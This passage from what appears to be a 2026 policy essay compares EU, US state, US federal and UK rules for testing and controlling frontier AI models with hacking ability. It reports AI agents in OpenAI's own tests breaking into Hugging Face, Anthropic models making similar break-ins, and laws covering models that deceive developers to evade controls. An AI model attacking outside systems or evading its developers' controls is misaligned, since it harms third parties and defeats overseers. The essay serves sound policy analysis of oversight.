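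The office can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as its first choice. The office may not have enough staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

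The AI Office gained its powers days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, called the incident a warning about two of the systemic risks in the Commission's guidance, cyber offence and loss of control. "We got lucky this time," she said. The law might not have applied to the incident, though, because the research model behind most of the attack wasn't for sale. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the duties begin when a company places a model on the European market, so Anthropic may also have stayed outside them by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

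California's SB 53 covers even models that developers use only internally. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model.

SB 53 is much weaker on hacking than on weapons. For biological and chemical weapons, its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives a person expert-level help. For hacking, the definition covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In the attacks that Anthropic reported in 2026, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so even a far more destructive attack of the same kind might not count.

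New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress could override both state laws. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), aims for a single national policy, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a later Senate draft would also override state laws but give the federal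 government more power in return. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

### Voluntary testing in the US and the UK

Federal testing in the United States is formally voluntary. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June, Trump signed executive order 14409, which gives the intelligence agencies a role. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

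Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the only rule in the table triggered by hacking ability itself. The government tests models against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

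Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median takeover of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so testers could fit in nearly 50 runs of that length in a row. But if a model passes all the existing tests, thirty days is much too short to build a new one, given that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

A classified benchmark has the advantage that models can't have memorised the answers, but nobody outside can judge whether it measures the right thing or whether the elicitation was good. Forlini (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework for its reviews either, and that only participating companies will know the details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI systems on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence. The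 government could meet much of this objection by publishing the token budget, the number of attempts and the rough results, while keeping the tasks secret.

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much government oversight a voluntary system can allow. OpenAI showed the model to the government before launch and began with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 government-approved organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared it for general release on 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, and the public got access two days later.

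No statute required any of this. Quartz (2026) notes that the government's list of approved users went beyond the order Trump had just signed, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company didn't consider the arrangement sustainable. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had described the order as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutions. A company that needs export licences, government contracts and goodwill can't easily refuse a request from the White House, so in practice the request may differ little from a licensing requirement. An important difference is that a licensing law would set out what a company has to show and how it can appeal, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate.

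The review also missed what was happening inside the company. OpenAI's system card rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical for hacking. In the week the model went on sale, agents in OpenAI's own tests, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face. CAISI may have measured the model's abilities well, but a review before public release isn't designed to find out how safely a company runs its experiments.

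Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar criticism of regulators in general. They argue that much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release. Their argument is persuasive for accidents like this one, but less so for attacks by criminals, who won't follow a containment rule.

In October the administration went further and told companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from Trump's new AI task force that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

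The UK's testing is voluntary. In its response on the cyber security of AI, the UK government promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful systems, but AISI still depends on developers' cooperation. That cooperation has given it good access. OpenAI, for example, let it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off before release. But AISI published its results about two weeks after the model came out, and a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

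*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, April 2026) argued that combining the EU and UK approaches could set an example for other governments. The approaches complement each other well because the Commission can compel a company to hand over a model but is short of staff, while AISI has experienced testers but no power to compel anyone.

### Which models does a rule catch?

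Training compute is a convenient trigger for legal requirements because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure without deciding what counts as a hardened target. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using compute as a first way to find the models that need attention, but warned that better data and algorithms could produce a dangerous model with less compute.

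A trigger based on training compute can miss capable models such as DeepSeek-R1. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi estimates that R1's training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. Yet by reasoning at length before it answered, R1 matched the reported performance of o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time.

It might seem that lawmakers could fix this by counting inference compute too. But a single attack uses far too little. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. If it uses 100 billion parameters at a time and an attack takes 50 million tokens, the total is

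2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 10¹⁹ operations,

which is a millionth of the EU's threshold. A regulator would have to notice an attack's computing in the middle of everyone else's ordinary use. Caparelli Piochi is right that inference changes what a model can do, but the remedy has to be better testing and not a bigger sum.

The threshold will also cover too many models over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies train models with over 10²⁵ operations, including some whose models are well behind the best. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs and vice-chairs said they intended its safety chapter for 5 to 15 providers and warned that the threshold might soon become unsuitable. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but only after someone discovers that it is dangerous.

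A rule based on a model's capability targets the right thing, but it is subject to every problem of measuring that capability. Suppose a rule applied to any model with an 80% time horizon of at least an hour on hacking tasks. The model that AISI estimated at 40 minutes or 4 hours, depending on the token budget, could be either exempt or covered. If compliance is expensive, developers also have a reason to test in ways that understate their models' capability. A capability rule therefore needs to specify the test conditions or have someone other than the developer choose them.

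California's revenue test, by contrast, is easy to apply but doesn't measure danger. It makes sense for paperwork requirements, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a safety framework. But a small firm could build an excellent hacking agent on someone else's open-weight model and escape the heavier duties.

Later modification is a problem for all of these triggers. European Commission guidelines treat a company that alters a model as a new provider only if the alteration takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning they reviewed usually took less than 1%, and Wei and colleagues' $36 improvement involved no training. Lowering the limit wouldn't help much, because a rule that covered $36 modifications would have to apply to students and hobbyists, and the people who most need regulating would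 ignore it. It is more realistic to require the original developer to allow for cheap improvements when testing the model.

### Rules that expect the test to be wrong

One way to allow for them is a safety margin, which sets the legal threshold below the level that would be dangerous. METR includes margins for uncertainty in its template for companies that follow the EU's code. The right size depends on how fast models improve and how long protection takes to build. Suppose a 40-hour horizon is dangerous and the safeguards for it take six months to prepare. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the developer has to start when its models reach

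40 / 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 16.5 hours.

If they double every 2.9 months, as AISI's data imply for large token budgets, it has to start at 9.5 hours. A wide margin will delay some models that would have been harmless, so defenders will get them later.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This is close to asking for a capability curve. The basic tests would cost a large developer only thousands of dollars per model. But an agent can call a model thousands of times, so a limit on each call doesn't limit the attack, and the rule should also specify a total budget. Open-weight models have no provider to set a maximum, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, so the tester has to guess how much a determined attacker would spend.

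Retesting models after release would show what they can do with new scaffolds and cheaper tokens. The EU's code requires a company to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if there is good reason to doubt the framework. The House draft from June would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Even two audits a year may be too few to track hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, so a model could appear and be replaced between two audits. Audits twice a year are better suited to checking a company's habits, such as whether staff respond to security alerts. Capability should be tested again after each major release or large fall in price.

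Outside evaluators reduce the incentive to test badly, but only if they get good access and more time than the two days between GPT-6 Astra's final rating and its release. Even independent evaluators will get wrong results if their tests are inadequate, and the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has exposed the limits of today's tests as well as of US governance.

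Incident reporting doesn't depend on predictions, and the events of July 2026 are a strong argument for it. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A company that doesn't disclose an incident deprives its rivals of that warning. However, the definitions of a reportable incident need work. Most of the incidents that California requires companies to report involve death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. It may have qualified under another provision, for models that deceive their developer to get around controls, but that is debatable. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would be easier to apply.

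Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Stan reports that the Senate draft would impose a "duty of care" on AI companies. But a victim would need to prove which model the attacker used, and investigators often can't tell whether a model was involved at all. Damages from the largest disasters could also exceed what the developer owns. Liability is probably most useful for accidents in a company's own tests, where the records show whose model did what.

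### Who may stop a model?

The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

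Amodei's plan would cover the months when only a company's own staff use a model, a period that EU law covers poorly and the US review of GPT-5.6 Sol did not cover. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the June decision to let the ExploitGym run continue after a security alert. The power to block training is harder to use well, because a regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and the scaling laws that predict its average error provide little information about how well it will hack. The proposed wait would require less prediction, since it starts only when a stronger model exists and testers can examine it.

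Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. The criticism has some merit. Anthropic can afford compliance staff and a small competitor may not, and any rule that discourages open-weight models would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views.

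But whether the rules would work doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, and the most expensive of them, the wait and the power to block training, would fall on the leading companies, including his own. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier, having the government pay and rotate the evaluators, and publishing the reasons for each decision. The existing review, which is secret and negotiated, is more open to capture than a published law would be.

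Competition from abroad is a stronger objection. A wait in the United States doesn't bind developers elsewhere. Leading open-weight models are about four to seven months behind, so if American companies lost three months and nobody else did, the gap could shrink to between one and four months. The loss might be smaller, because the wait only stops companies from using the new model for AI research. A government that adopts the plan would still want an agreement with China, or at least a plan for what to do without one.

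### The case for putting defence first

Every rule on AI models has to deal with uncertainty about what the models can do. Fixing a hospital's old servers helps regardless of the models' capabilities, and it also helps against foreign models, stolen models and human attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski, like the NCSC, stress ordinary good practice. They wrote in August 2026 that AI exploits existing gaps but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound".

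The American order is mostly a defence programme. It directs federal agencies to strengthen their own systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. This priority is sensible because AI now finds flaws much faster than software makers repair them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the AI systems covered by the accompanying model review may strengthen defences but also make sophisticated attacks easier.

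The argument for relying on defence alone has weakened since August. The takeovers of Zero Energy, despite their caveats, suggest that good practice alone may not keep the best models out. Hardening is also slow. If an organisation needs three years to replace its equipment, rules that delay dangerous capabilities are most useful while it remains exposed. Defence should get the larger share of public money because it works even if the tests are wrong, but that isn't a reason to drop the rules on models.

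In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) see a gap in European policy here. They want the EU to monitor autonomous agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American frontier models. Monitoring would provide evidence of what agents actually do, which tests before release can't. It would be most practical at the networks that agents attack, because nobody can watch an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer.

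Their concern about dependence was borne out when the US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, and European organisations that used them for defence had no say. The EU's own rules, meant to protect Europe from such models, may also have delayed its defenders' access to one. CEPA suggests that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from Europeans partly to avoid duties that would begin once the model was on the market, though it also blames falling trust between Washington and its allies. The EU could reduce the risk of such delays by letting vetted defenders use a model early while the AI Office tests it, and applying the full duties on wider release.
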